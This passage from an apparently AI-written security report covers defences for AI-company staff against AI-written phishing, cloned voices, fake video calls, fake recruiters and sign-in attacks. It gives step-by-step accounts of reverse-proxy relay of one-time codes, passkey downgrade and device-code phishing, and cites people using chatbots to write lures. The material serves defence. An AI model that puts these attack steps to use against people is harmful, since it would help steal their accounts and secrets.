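None of these experiments went beyond a single email, so they didn't measure what happens when an AI system answers the target's questions for three weeks before asking for anything, as TA419's operators might have done and as some romance scammers reportedly do. Current models can sustain such a correspondence, so a long and knowledgeable exchange is no longer evidence that anyone has put much time into it.

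### Why junior staff become worth attacking

An attacker who wants money will write to someone if the expected return exceeds the cost of the email. The expected profit per target is

*p* × *q* × *V* − *c*,

where *p* is the chance of a click, *q* the chance that a click gives the attacker a usable account, *V* the value of that account and *c* the cost of the email. The example below takes its click rates, working time and AI cost from the Braunschweig experiment. The wage and the value of *q* are assumptions.

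| | Tailored by a person | Tailored by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click (measured) | 24.2% | 10.0% |
| Work per email (measured) | 7 minutes | $0.03 of computing |
| Cost per email, at $30 an hour (assumed) | $3.50 | $0.03 |
| Chance that a click gives a usable account (assumed) | 5% | 5% |
| Account value at which the attacker breaks even | $289 | $6 |

Suppose also that a junior employee's account is worth $50 to the attacker. Writing to that employee by hand loses him about $2.90 on average, while an AI-written email earns him about 22 cents, even though it is less than half as likely to work. At a company with 2,000 employees, of whom 40 can read the model weights, an attacker working by hand would concentrate on the 40. With AI, he can also write to the other 1,960 for about $59 and should expect to get into about ten of their accounts. Any of the ten would let him write to Dana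 from a real colleague's address.

The example leaves out the cost of building the software, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at 260 hours of work, or about $16,000. A thief could not recover that from one company at 22 cents per employee, but he could reuse the software elsewhere, and coding tools have probably reduced the work since. The expense would be negligible for a foreign intelligence service.

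An attacker who sends tailored emails to 2,000 people gives each of them a chance to report one, so a spy who values secrecy may still prefer to write to three. If the attacker does write to everyone and someone reports an email, the security team can't find the others by searching for the same text. It has to search for what they share, such as the sender's domain or the site behind the link. The Braunschweig emails came from a small set of invented senders, and Czybik and colleagues note that the sender names could have exposed them.

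### Cloned voices

Cloning a voice takes only a short recording, and many researchers have hours of talks and podcasts online. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners thought a clone and the original were the same person about 80% of the time.

People often misjudge whether a voice is real, even when they know that some are fake. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, analysed an online game in which 1,768 volunteers tried to tell real recordings from fakes. The volunteers recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as players in a 2021 version, but only 64.1% of the real voices, down from 72.7% in 2021. They recognised 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial voice services, which an attacker can easily buy.

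*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) found even more indiscriminate suspicion in a survey of 4,100 American adults, who heard a recording or read a transcript of a call. According to the researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, those who heard recordings correctly labelled 70.3% of the AI voices but recognised human callers only 24% to 46% of the time. If human and AI calls were equally common, they would have been right about half the time overall, no better than guessing.

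Practice does not help people much in telling AI voices from human ones. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played 30 people about 12 minutes of labelled human and AI voices. The listeners' brains began to respond differently to the two kinds of voice, but the listeners barely got better at identifying them. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who learned after every clip whether they had been right, improved from 67% accuracy in their first five rounds to 71% after 15, then levelled off. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up. Teaching staff to listen for a fake is therefore a poor use of training time, and may make them doubt real calls from colleagues.

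In the survey, 16.5% of people said they would or might do what a caller asked, and up to 36% said so when the caller had the cloned voice of a sister in distress. How persuasive they found the caller predicted compliance better than anything else, whether or not they thought the voice was AI. But they were imagining a call, and the compliance figures include people who said only that they might comply.

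*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) used a setting closer to a workplace. An AI system phoned 240 paid participants who were playing a company secretary and tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's private number. The participants knew they were in a study, but not that the caller was an AI or what it wanted. Over half (52%) gave away the information, as did 77% of those who had received no warning about the risk. The rates would probably be lower among real employees, because the information was fictitious and participants had nothing to lose by sharing it. The higher rate among unwarned participants still suggests that even a simple warning about phone calls helps.

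AI has cut the cost of scam calls less than that of scam emails. The voice study by Heiding and colleagues estimated that scam calls made by people lose about $27 an hour at US wages, while those made with the best AI voices earn $1 to $3 an hour. Criminals could therefore start calling staff in large numbers, but the profit is small. A spy who wants one researcher's password would not need the calls to make money.

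### Fake video calls

Most training courses cite a fraud, reported in 2024, in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. It shows that a fake call can deceive an employee with real authority, but not how often criminals try this.

Laboratory results are better for video than for voice. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), 31 people with normal hearing judged 88.0% of clips correctly. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants scored 76.4%, mostly because they rejected more of the genuine clips. Training that tells everyone to watch for odd speech and lip movements will therefore serve some staff badly. Participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) accepted over a quarter of the fakes as real. Everyone in these studies watched recorded clips and knew they were supposed to judge them. An employee on a live call is thinking about the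 meeting and may blame a strange-looking face on a bad connection.

Even 88% accuracy would be useless for everyday calls. Suppose one call in 1,000 is fake, which is surely more than most companies get, and an employee judges both real and fake calls with 88% accuracy. In 1,000 calls she would probably catch the fake one, but she would also accuse about 120 real colleagues, and after a week of this she would stop accusing anyone.

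Employees are sometimes advised to ask a caller to do something on camera that face-swapping software handles badly. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested such challenges on two programs, but with only six volunteers, all from one broad ethnic group. The software also improves quickly, so a challenge that works now may fail within months. A challenge is harmless as an extra step, but an employee should not treat a caller who passes it as verified.

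### What attackers have been seen doing

Published reports of real attacks describe less automation than the experiments show to be possible. In June 2026, Microsoft reported on campaigns that used the names of AI products as bait, combined with older tactics such as urgent messages and chains of redirects. One campaign emailed people at more than 2,000 organisations in three days about a supposed breach of Claude's usage rules. More than half of the targets were in information technology. The report ends by recommending Microsoft's own security products, so it is not independent evidence that they work.

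Within hours of the Chinese company DeepSeek previewing its V4 model in April 2026, someone set up a fake DeepSeek page on the code-sharing site GitHub, with the real logo and genuine test results. When Microsoft searched Bing for the model's weights four days later, the fake page was the first result. Its downloads contained software that steals passwords and other data. Staff who routinely try out rivals' models, particularly engineers, should start from the developer's own website and run new downloads on an isolated machine.

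OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives direct evidence of misuse. Users who prompted ChatGPT in Chinese had it write social media posts in English, Italian and Japanese, some in the voice of invented Americans. The posts were propaganda rather than phishing, and hardly anyone engaged with them, but the same skills would help a spy pose convincingly as a foreign academic. SweetSpecter's apparent use of ChatGPT to prepare lures is closer to phishing.

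Voice phishing of employees is well documented, though the callers are often human. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) relays the security company Mandiant's findings on a 2025 campaign in which callers tricked employees at dozens of organisations into granting access. Mandiant describes a live person steering the conversation. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) refers to a recent rise in attempts with cloned voices but gives no figures.

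Security teams can rarely tell whether AI wrote an email or spoke on an unrecorded call, so these reports probably miss some uses of AI. They still suggest that a company should not drop its training on ordinary phone calls to make room for training on deepfakes.

### What to stop teaching

Training should first drop the advice to look for spelling mistakes and awkward phrasing. Participants in the 2024 experiment found the presentation of the AI-written emails as trustworthy as that of the experts' email. The advice now mostly casts suspicion on honest colleagues who aren't writing in their first language. Staff may also need a reminder that personal details don't prove a message is genuine, since about 40% of the people who received AI-written emails said these details made them trust the message.

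The sender's address is still worth checking, and participants found it suspicious more often than any other feature. But checking it doesn't help when the attacker has taken over a real account. Caller ID is even less reliable. *It Really Worked!*, a small study with seven pairs of relatives or friends, combined a familiar cloned voice with a number the recipient trusted.

Pressure and secrecy remain useful warning signs, particularly when someone resists being checked. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) proposes judging a call by the conversation instead of the face. In its invented example, a fake chief executive asks an employee to skip the normal approval, then deflects her request to confirm with the finance chief. Nobody has tested the proposed scoring on real calls, but it is easy to teach employees that a caller's objection to a check is a good reason to make one.

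### Checks that work against a perfect imitation

Staff do not have to notice anything wrong if the type of request triggers a second-channel check. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports that many of the 37 people in its focus groups said they would call a relative directly to confirm a suspicious call, but notes that this requires them to suspect the call first. An AI company can remove the need for suspicion by listing the requests that always need a check, such as resetting a sign-in method, widening permissions, sending code or unpublished results, installing software and making a payment. The list should also include the first link, file or sign-in request from a stranger.

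The check itself has five steps:

1. End the call or leave the message unanswered. There is no need to accuse anyone, and "I'll call you straight back" is enough.
2. Find the person's number in the company directory, or use one saved earlier. For an outsider, use the website of their institution. Never use a number, link or address that came with the request.
3. Ask about the specific request ("Did you just ask me to add someone to the weights group?"), since "Is everything all right?" will get a yes.
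4. If the person doesn't answer, wait. Urgency does not change the rule.
5. If the person knows nothing about the request, tell the security team at once, because the attacker may already be calling someone else.

The channel used to check a message has to be independent of the one it arrived on. At many companies one sign-in opens email, chat and video calls, so an attacker with a stolen session could send an email and then confirm in chat that it is genuine. A phone call or a walk to the colleague's desk avoids this. But if the directory lets people change their own phone number without approval, the attacker could replace the colleague's number with his own.

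*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) recommends that two people independently check and approve the most serious requests. An attacker with an independent 10% chance of fooling each person has a 1% chance of fooling both. If the second person approves because the first did, that chance rises to 10%.

Code words are a useful backup when a call-back is impossible, for example when a colleague has lost her phone abroad. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* recommends them but doesn't test whether people remember to ask for them. A word shared by 2,000 employees will leak, so each small team should agree on its own in person, keep it out of email and chat, and replace it after each use in case an impostor was listening.

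Verification checks don't work if senior people can waive them. Impostors pose as the chief executive because employees are reluctant to question one. The chief executive should tell staff that she will never ask them to skip a check, and should publicly thank the first person who makes her wait for one. A rule with no exceptions also protects junior employees, who can say that the company requires a verification call.

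No published trial appears to have measured how often employees follow such a procedure or how many attacks it stops. The case for it is that it works the same way however good the fake is. A company could test it by having its security team call staff in the cloned voice of a consenting executive, request something on the list and count how many call back. Staff should know beforehand that such calls may happen, as with surprise phishing tests.

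### Using AI for defence

Conventional filters offer little protection against tailored emails. When Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one of 3,949. Language models can do much better, but performance varies widely by model. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. It flagged every AI-written email but only 81% of the ordinary phishing emails from public databases. GPT-4o flagged 15% of the AI-written emails that the researchers had sent to participants.

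Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The true rate could be as high as 15% and still produce none in 18. If 2,000 employees each receive 50 outside emails a day, even a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 1,000 emails daily, many of them from strangers that researchers need to hear from. At the study's price of $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, screening all 100,000 would cost $300 to $900 a day. A company should test a filter on a few weeks of its own email before buying it, and at first use it only to label unusual requests from new senders, not to block them.

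Employees can also ask an AI assistant about a particular message. The models in the study did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked to identify its intent, and they often sensibly recommended confirming through another channel. An assistant's answer that the email looks fine should not replace that confirmation.

Voice detectors have a similar weakness to email filters. The one that Müller and Choong built was right 94.5% of the time, but only about 84% on fakes from one of the newer families of voice models, and the researchers warn that detectors often fail on systems they have not encountered. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells voice technology. A help desk that takes hundreds of calls a day might use a detector to decide which to examine first, but an employee who is going to call back anyway does not need one.

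AI can tailor training as easily as it tailors attacks. The Braunschweig experiment was a training exercise, and everyone who clicked saw advice on recognising phishing, but the researchers did not measure whether those people did better afterwards. A company that repeats the exercise should take the same precautions. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four that were unsuitable. They also kept the profiles, which would have saved a real attacker most of the work, on secured servers and arranged to delete them when the study ended.

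## Using sign-in methods that resist phishing

Many lures are meant only to bring an employee to a fake sign-in page. Training only slightly reduces the number of people who get there, and AI-written emails will probably increase it. But a company can make those clicks matter much less by choosing a sign-in method that doesn't work on a fake page.

### How a fake page defeats one-time codes

Many companies protect accounts with a password and a one-time code, usually six digits from a text message or an app. The code stops an attacker who has only the password. It does not stop reverse-proxy phishing, also known as adversary-in-the-middle phishing, in which a fake page relays the victim's sign-in to the real site. Suppose that Dana follows the link in her workshop invitation:

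1. The attacker's server fetches the real sign-in page and displays it to Dana at an address the attacker owns.
2. Dana types her password. The server passes it to the real site, which accepts it and asks for a code.
3. The server shows Dana the request. She types the code from her phone, and the server passes it on within a second or two, before it expires.
4. The real site accepts the code and issues a session cookie. The cookie goes to the attacker's server, because the site has been dealing with that computer all along.
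5. The attacker loads the cookie into his own browser and has Dana's access. His server sends her on to a harmless page about the workshop.

The code was genuine, and nobody used it twice. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from its digital identity rules, explains that typing a code does not tie it to a particular session, so an impostor can pass it on. If Dana later changes her password, the attacker may keep his access until the company also cancels her sessions.

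Attackers can buy or download the software for this, and TA419 adapted an open-source kit. Between 14 and 16 April 2026, Microsoft saw one campaign send fake conduct-review notices to more than 35,000 people at over 13,000 organisations. Microsoft's advice included using an authenticator app for accounts that still need a password. An app is better than a password alone, but the campaign's relay could have captured the app's codes too.

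### Why a passkey fails on the wrong site

A passkey is a cryptographic credential that works only on the site it was created for. It can be stored on a phone, a laptop or a hardware security key (a small device that plugs into a USB port or taps against a phone). Passkeys use the FIDO2 and WebAuthn standards. WebAuthn covers how websites and browsers use them.

When Dana registers a passkey, her device creates a pair of mathematically linked keys for that site. The private key makes signatures, and the device never sends it to the site. The site receives the public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. Each later sign-in works as follows:

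1. The site sends a challenge, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The browser checks the address of the page and looks for a passkey that belongs to it.
3. Dana approves the sign-in with a fingerprint, her face, a PIN or a touch on the key.
4. Her device signs the challenge together with the site's address. In simplified form, signature = Sign(private key, challenge + address).
5. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the challenge and the address are the right ones.

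Suppose the real site is login.example.com and the fake one is login.examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. The fake page can relay the real challenge, but Dana's browser finds no passkey for examp1e.com. If the page asks for the passkey for example.com, the browser refuses because Dana is on a different site. If she creates a new passkey on the fake site, the real site will reject it because it has no matching public key. An old signature won't work either, because each sign-in uses a new challenge.

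Even if Dana fully believes in the workshop, she has nothing to give the attacker. NIST's definition of phishing resistance requires it to work "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person signing in). A passkey on Dana's phone can also sign her in on a nearby laptop. She scans a QR code, and the two devices use Bluetooth to confirm that they are close together, which makes it much harder for a distant attacker to trick her into approving a sign-in on his laptop.

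An attacker might get past the address check by fraudulently obtaining a security certificate for the real address and diverting Dana's traffic. This is far harder than using a phishing kit. NIST considers it more secure to sign details of the encrypted connection itself, as US government smart cards do. An AI company that expects to be targeted by the most capable states might use smart cards for its few most sensitive systems.

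### Comparing the common methods

| Method | What the employee does | Can a fake page relay it? | Other weaknesses | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text code | Types a code from a text message | Yes | An attacker may take over the phone number | Replace first |
| App code | Types a code from an app | Yes | The employee can read it out to a caller | Temporary |
| Push approval with number matching | Types a number from the sign-in page into an app | Yes, by showing the real number | A caller can supply the number | Temporary |
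| Synced passkey | Unlocks a phone or laptop | No | An attacker who takes over the cloud account may get a copy | Most staff |
| Hardware key | Touches the key and enters a PIN | No | Easy to lose, so everyone needs a spare | Administrators and staff with access to weights |

With older push approvals, an attacker who had the password could send repeated requests until the employee approved one to make them stop. Number matching prevents most accidental approvals by making the employee type a number. NIST no longer accepts approvals in which the user only compares numbers, because people approve without comparing them. Typing the number doesn't stop phishing, however, because an employee who believes she is signing in will type it.

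NIST's "restricted" category contains only codes sent over the phone network. An organisation that still uses them has to offer an alternative, explain the risk to users and plan for when NIST withdraws them.

### Evidence from companies that switched

Google began requiring security keys for its staff in early 2017. In 2018 it said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since then. Google reported this itself, and there was no comparison group, but zero losses among so many people over more than a year are hard to attribute to luck.

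In July 2022, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, received text messages linking to a fake sign-in page. Three entered their passwords. The attackers tried to use the passwords but could not get past the hardware keys that Cloudflare also required. A very similar attack at about the same time succeeded against Twilio, a communications company.

Technical skill is a poor substitute for phishing-resistant sign-in. In September 2025, attackers used a well-written email and a fake site at npmjs.help to phish developers who publish on npm, a widely used library of JavaScript code. Ullrich (2025) argues in *Why You Need Phishing Resistant Authentication NOW* that anybody will fall for a well-targeted email. That is an exaggeration, but an AI company should not exempt its engineers from phishing-resistant sign-in just because they know how phishing works.

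In a survey of 1,400 decision-makers in ten countries, FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) found that 68% of organisations with 500 or more employees were deploying, piloting or rolling out passkeys for staff. This figure comes from the industry body that promotes passkeys, and it includes pilots, which may cover only a handful of people. According to a summary of the same survey by Descope, an identity company, passkeys were the main staff sign-in method at only 30% of organisations, while 57% relied mainly on passwords or other methods open to phishing.

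In September 2024, the FIDO Alliance commissioned a survey that found 87% of companies were deploying passkeys. That survey covered only the US and UK, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't mean that companies stopped deploying them.

### What NIST requires

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) define three levels of confidence in a sign-in. The middle level requires two factors, such as a password and a device, and the service must offer at least one phishing-resistant option. Federal agencies must also require their staff, contractors and partners to use phishing-resistant sign-in on federal systems. The highest level also requires a private key that cannot leave its hardware, which rules out synced passkeys. Staff must sign in again at least every 12 hours, and the session should end after 15 minutes without activity.

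The guidelines don't generally bind private companies, though AI staff who work on federal systems will have to meet them. They are still a sensible benchmark. An AI company could require the highest level for anyone who can read model weights, change permissions or reset other people's accounts, and synced passkeys for everyone else. If the company only offered passkeys, as the middle level allows, the least careful employees would keep using codes.

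### What still gets through, and how to stop it

An attacker can get around a passkey by making the sign-in service offer a weaker method. In August 2025, Proofpoint's *Don't Phish-let Me Down* demonstrated this with a relay that identified the victim's browser to Microsoft's sign-in service as Safari on Windows, a combination on which Microsoft did not support passkeys. The victim saw an error message and a list of other sign-in methods. If she chose an app code, the attack continued as usual. The attack worked only on accounts with another sign-in method, but Proofpoint found that most administrators keep one for recovery.

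Proofpoint had not seen criminals use this technique, and suggested that they had easier targets. Those will become rarer as passkeys spread. In *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?* (2021), Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues had already studied ways of talking people into using a weaker sign-in method. The defence is to delete the other methods and refuse sign-ins without a passkey, even if an employee then has to switch browsers.

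**Device-code phishing** abuses a sign-in method meant for meeting-room screens and some programming tools, which can't easily display a sign-in page. The screen or tool shows a short code, which the user enters on the real site from another device. An attacker can start such a sign-in on his own computer and send the code to a victim. If she enters it on Microsoft's real site and approves the request, Microsoft gives the attacker a token that opens her account. Her passkey doesn't prevent this, because she is signing in at the correct address.

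TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* describes a campaign that the company Push Security reported in November 2026. Fake websites advertised an OpenAI livestream, a private SpaceX briefing and an Anthropic presentation, with rewards such as a free ChatGPT Pro subscription. Visitors who chose to sign in with Google were sent to a reverse-proxy page. A passkey would have defeated this attack if the account had no fallback sign-in method. Visitors who chose Microsoft were given a device code, then sent to a second fake page designed to collect their password and cookies too.

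The attackers used Kali365, a ready-made phishing service that *Meet Kali365* (Amir, 2026) describes as sold in tiers. Push Security did not know how the links reached people, and TechRadar does not mention any victims at AI companies. Staff at such companies would have little use for a free chatbot subscription, but many would be curious about a rival's private briefing.

Administrators can block this attack in Microsoft Entra and Google Workspace, which many companies use to manage accounts, according to Digital Matters' *Device Code Phishing* (2026). An AI company should first find out which of its engineers' tools need device codes, then allow codes only for those tools and only on company-managed machines. It should also teach staff to enter a code only if it appears on a device in front of them that they have just tried to sign in to.

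An attacker can get into an employee's email and files without her password or passkey by persuading her to approve a malicious app. The permission request is a genuine one from Microsoft or Google, and if she clicks "Allow", the attacker often keeps access even after she changes her password or passkey. AI staff try many new tools that connect to email and calendars, so the request may look routine. The company should let staff connect only apps that an administrator has approved, answer requests for approval within a day or so, and regularly remove apps nobody uses.

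*Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes callers who posed as a help desk and told employees that they needed to register a new passkey. Bordjiba works for Okta, which sells sign-in systems. The caller sent the employee to a fake Microsoft page, where an operator collected her password and then chose the next page to match what the real site required. This could be a field for a code from a text or app, or the number she had to enter for number matching. The operator could then have her save a "recovery key" of random words, which has no known role in registering a Microsoft passkey. Okta thinks this kept her busy while the attacker registered his own passkey on her account.

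Okta inferred the last step from the phishing software and had not directly observed the compromise of a Microsoft account. In a September report on similar calls, Microsoft (2026) found that the passkey story was often only a pretext for a relay or device-code attack, after which the attackers added their own phone number or authenticator app. Either way, the attacker has his own way of signing in, so the security team has to change the employee's password, cancel all her sessions and remove every sign-in method she doesn't recognise.

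The callers often used personal phone numbers, so the employee's memory of the call may be the only evidence of how the attack began. *IT Help Desk Impersonation Lets Hackers Bypass MFA* (Paganini, 2026) describes similar attackers who stole company data and then demanded money. A spy would have no reason to reveal himself by making such a demand.

The employee should hang up and call the help desk at the number in the company directory. The company should accept new sign-in methods only from a managed laptop, and only after the employee has signed in with an existing passkey. Bordjiba recommends such restrictions.

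An attacker may phone the real help desk pretending to be an employee, say that she has lost her security key, and ask for a temporary password. Her start date and her manager's name are easy to find, and the attacker may have cloned her voice. The help desk should therefore be able only to start the recovery procedure during a call, not to reset the account, however convincing or upset the caller is.

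**Malware that steals sessions.** Once Dana has signed in, malware on her laptop can copy the session cookie from her browser, no matter how she signed in. Some services can tie a session to a key in the laptop's hardware, so a copied cookie won't work on another device. Companies should turn this on where it's available, and allow only managed laptops verified by such a key to open sensitive systems. Weaker checks may not be enough. Mascellino reports that TA419's relayed sign-ins also passed Microsoft's conditional access checks, the rules companies set for when to allow a sign-in.

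Short sessions give only limited protection. In one intrusion that Microsoft investigated, the attacker was listing the victim's applications within two minutes of the first sign-in attempt, was requesting access to company documents after 11 minutes, and continued for about an hour. A 12-hour limit would have ended the session far too late, and an inactivity limit does not stop an attacker who stays active. Requiring a fresh touch of the hardware key for each sensitive action works better. Malware that controls Dana's laptop could still wait for her to approve something and misuse that approval, so copying the weights should also require a second person's approval.

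### A rollout for an AI company

In the 2024 survey, 39% of companies gave priority to staff with access to intellectual property, 39% to administrators and 34% to executives, according to Help Net Security's *Goodbye passwords?*. An AI company could reasonably use this order:

1. Administrators of the sign-in system and help-desk staff, because anyone who can reset Dana's account can get into it.
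2. Everyone who can read model weights, control the training clusters or change production code.
3. Executives, their assistants, recruiters and policy staff, who hear from many strangers.
4. All other employees and contractors, within a few months.

Each person should register two hardware keys, or a hardware key and a passkey on a managed device. NIST also recommends at least two ways of signing in, to reduce the need for account recovery. At an assumed $50 each, two keys for 2,000 people would cost $200,000. Setting them up would add $100,000, assuming half an hour per person and $100 per hour of staff time. At the same hourly rate, an hour-long annual course would cost $200,000 in staff time every year.

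Rolling out passkeys gives attackers a pretext for contacting staff. Since May 2026, Microsoft has let administrators prompt staff to register passkeys, and Bordjiba thinks the fake help-desk calls were well timed to exploit this. An AI company can avoid much of the problem by handing out keys in person and telling everyone beforehand that nobody will ever phone them about a passkey.

Someone who loses one key signs in with the other and reports the loss the same day. Someone who loses both should visit the office with identity documents. For a remote employee, the help desk could call the manager on the number in the directory, arrange an in-person identity check near the employee's home, and wait a day before restoring access to weights. This will annoy the few people who need it, but an easier procedure would also be easier for attackers to exploit.

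NIST requires that the account's owner receive a notice after every account recovery or newly added sign-in method, with instructions in case they didn't request it. That may not be enough, since a victim of the fake help desk expects such a notice. The notice should also state that real registrations happen only in person, and give a number to call.

Contractors need the same keys as employees for the same access, and the company should set an end date on every contractor's account. Some contractors sign in through their own employer's system, so the AI company's protection is only as good as that employer's sign-in method. Giving these contractors a separate account and a managed laptop is safer when they work with code and weights.

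**Removing the old methods.** Once both keys have worked for about two weeks, the company should remove the employee's phone number, app codes and password as ways to sign in. Postponing this for even a few awkward cases undoes much of the benefit. If 40 of 2,000 accounts still accept a code and each owner has a 10% chance of completing a relayed sign-in, an attacker who writes to all 40 has about a 98.5% chance of getting into at least one.

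### Checking that no weaker method remains

A setting labelled "passkeys required" is not proof, because older email programs, VPNs and recovery pages may follow different rules. The security team should check in several ways:

- List every sign-in method on every account, and investigate anything other than a passkey or hardware key.
- Search the last 30 days of sign-in logs for successful sign-ins by any other method.
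- Run a reverse-proxy kit against a test account, including from a browser that does not support passkeys.
- Try a device code and an unapproved app on the same account.
- Have a colleague phone the help desk and ask for a reset, with the help-desk manager's agreement.

The team should repeat these checks every few months and after any change to the sign-in system, since a new supplier can bring passwords back. The list also has to include accounts outside the main system, such as those on code-sharing sites, cloud providers and the package libraries where engineers publish. Automated programs sign in with stored keys instead of passkeys, and those keys need their own inventory and expiry dates.

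### What no sign-in method can stop

A passkey cannot stop an employee from describing an unpublished training method to a stranger at dinner, taking a bribe, emailing a file to an impostor or approving a request from an attacker posing as a colleague. NIST acknowledges that its levels aren't meant to protect against people who willingly give away their credentials, and they have even less effect on people who give away what they know.

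Some online attacks also involve no fake sign-in page. *We coined the poisoned tenant attack in 2023* (Jennings, 2026) describes how someone created an OpenAI organisation in Push Security's name in June 2026 and invited specific Push employees to join it. An employee who accepted would be on OpenAI's real site, where her passkey would work normally. If she then uploaded confidential code to the shared workspace, she might be giving it to the attacker. Staff need to know that a successful passkey sign-in confirms the site's address but not who invited them.

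## Checking recruiters and paid consulting offers

A passkey doesn't stop someone from paying an employee to write down what she knows. Intelligence services have done this for years by posing as recruiters or consultants. Nearly all the known targets worked for governments. AI staff are harder to protect because the genuine recruiters who contact them behave much like the fake ones.

### From a small report to inside information

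The usual sequence appears in the Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a warning that the domestic security services of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued on 3 June 2026. Applied to Dana, it might go like this:

1. A consultancy in Singapore sends Dana a flattering message about her latest paper, or she answers its advert. Recruiters increasingly rely on adverts, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. Someone who made the first move has less reason to wonder why a stranger chose her, and her CV tells the recruiter what she can reach.
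2. The firm has a professional website, a contract and a pleasant interviewer on a video call. Dana now thinks of it as an ordinary client.
3. The firm pays her $500 for a short trial report on published ways to make models cheaper to run. The work is harmless, and the payment seems to prove that the firm is real. If she hasn't told her employer, she also has something to hide.
4. The recruiter suggests an encrypted messaging app, because the client values confidentiality. Plenty of honest clients do. On the app, the job site can no longer spot the conversation and close the recruiter's account.
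5. The client offers $3,000 for a second report, on which of those published methods the leading labs really use. Dana has already written about the methods, so this looks like a small addition. To refuse, she would have to give up the money and admit to herself what the first report may have been for.

The agencies describe the steps but did not test why they work, so these explanations are inferences.

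Suspected spies posing as recruiters sometimes ask for inside information in the first assignment. In late 2025, a firm called Foresight and Strategy interviewed a former senior State Department official online, then asked for a 1,000-word brief on US policy towards Venezuela that would draw on conversations with the official's colleagues, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research*. The official became suspicious at that point. A harmless first assignment might have delayed the suspicion.

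OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how such messages are written. ChatGPT users, probably in China, asked for emails from "Nimbus Hub Consulting", supposedly a Hong Kong firm. The emails were to say that the recipient's background made them a perfect fit, promise bonuses for vaguely described work, call the work relaxing and confidential, and move quickly to a video call. One user also wanted help installing live face-swapping software. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails. But *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank in Washington, reports that a congressional staffer received a $10,000 offer from someone claiming to work for Nimbus Hub and reported it to his supervisors.

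### The seizures and the firms that replaced them

The Five Eyes warning blames China's military intelligence services, but China's foreign ministry called the allegation fabricated. A week later, on 10 June, the Justice Department announced that it had seized 13 websites of fake consultancies and nonprofits. An affidavit, which needed only to show probable cause, alleges that the operators had been creating the sites since November 2023, used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and pressed candidates for "insider" information. The operators deny that any government was involved.

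Researchers had been exposing similar firms for more than a year. In May 2025, FDD (2025) described four apparently fake firms that shared a server with a real Chinese company, Smiao Intelligence. One advertised on Craigslist for recently laid-off US government employees. Its advert linked to a website that appeared to be copied from a New Jersey roofing company's. In September, FDD (2025) described a separate group that included Foresight and Strategy, whose chief executive was supposedly called John Doe. FDD's Max Lesser later found more than 100 linked websites, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications*, though nobody knows how many people they deceived.

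The practice has continued despite exposure and seizures. Foresight and Strategy approached the State Department official after FDD had named it. Within about a month of the seizures, FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) reported four more suspicious sites, all registered in 2026 and made with the same AI website builder. FDD acknowledges that the evidence does not firmly tie them to Chinese intelligence. A company can circulate a list of known fake firms, but staff also need a way to check a firm that nobody has exposed yet.

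### Who the known targets were

Nobody has published a count of targets by profession, but the accounts from FDD, Nextgov/FCW, OpenAI and the Justice Department allow a rough comparison. The oldest case involves Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who set up a fake consultancy in 2018 and passed the CVs he received to Chinese intelligence.

| Case | Current or former officials and military | AI researchers |
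|---|---|---|
| Yeo's fake consultancy | Over 90% of more than 400 CVs | None reported |
| US prosecutions announced in 2025 | At least five cases | None reported |
| The 13 seized websites | The main targets | Not mentioned |
| Nimbus Hub | One congressional staffer, and draft emails to state officials and policy analysts | None reported |
| Foresight and Strategy | One former State Department official | None reported |
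| Smiao network | Adverts for laid-off federal staff | One example on a fake firm's website |

None of these accounts, therefore, shows a sham consultancy contacting an AI researcher. Lesser told The Japan Times (2025) that the Smiao network was targeting "former government employees and AI researchers", but the published evidence that it targeted AI researchers is thin. Dustrategy, one of the fake firms, had listed an AI researcher among the "case studies" on its website, and the page was gone by mid-March 2025. The listing suggests that the firm was interested in AI researchers, but not that it wrote to one. TA419 approached a few AI experts with offers of collaboration, but Reuters reported that the emails led to websites built to steal passwords.

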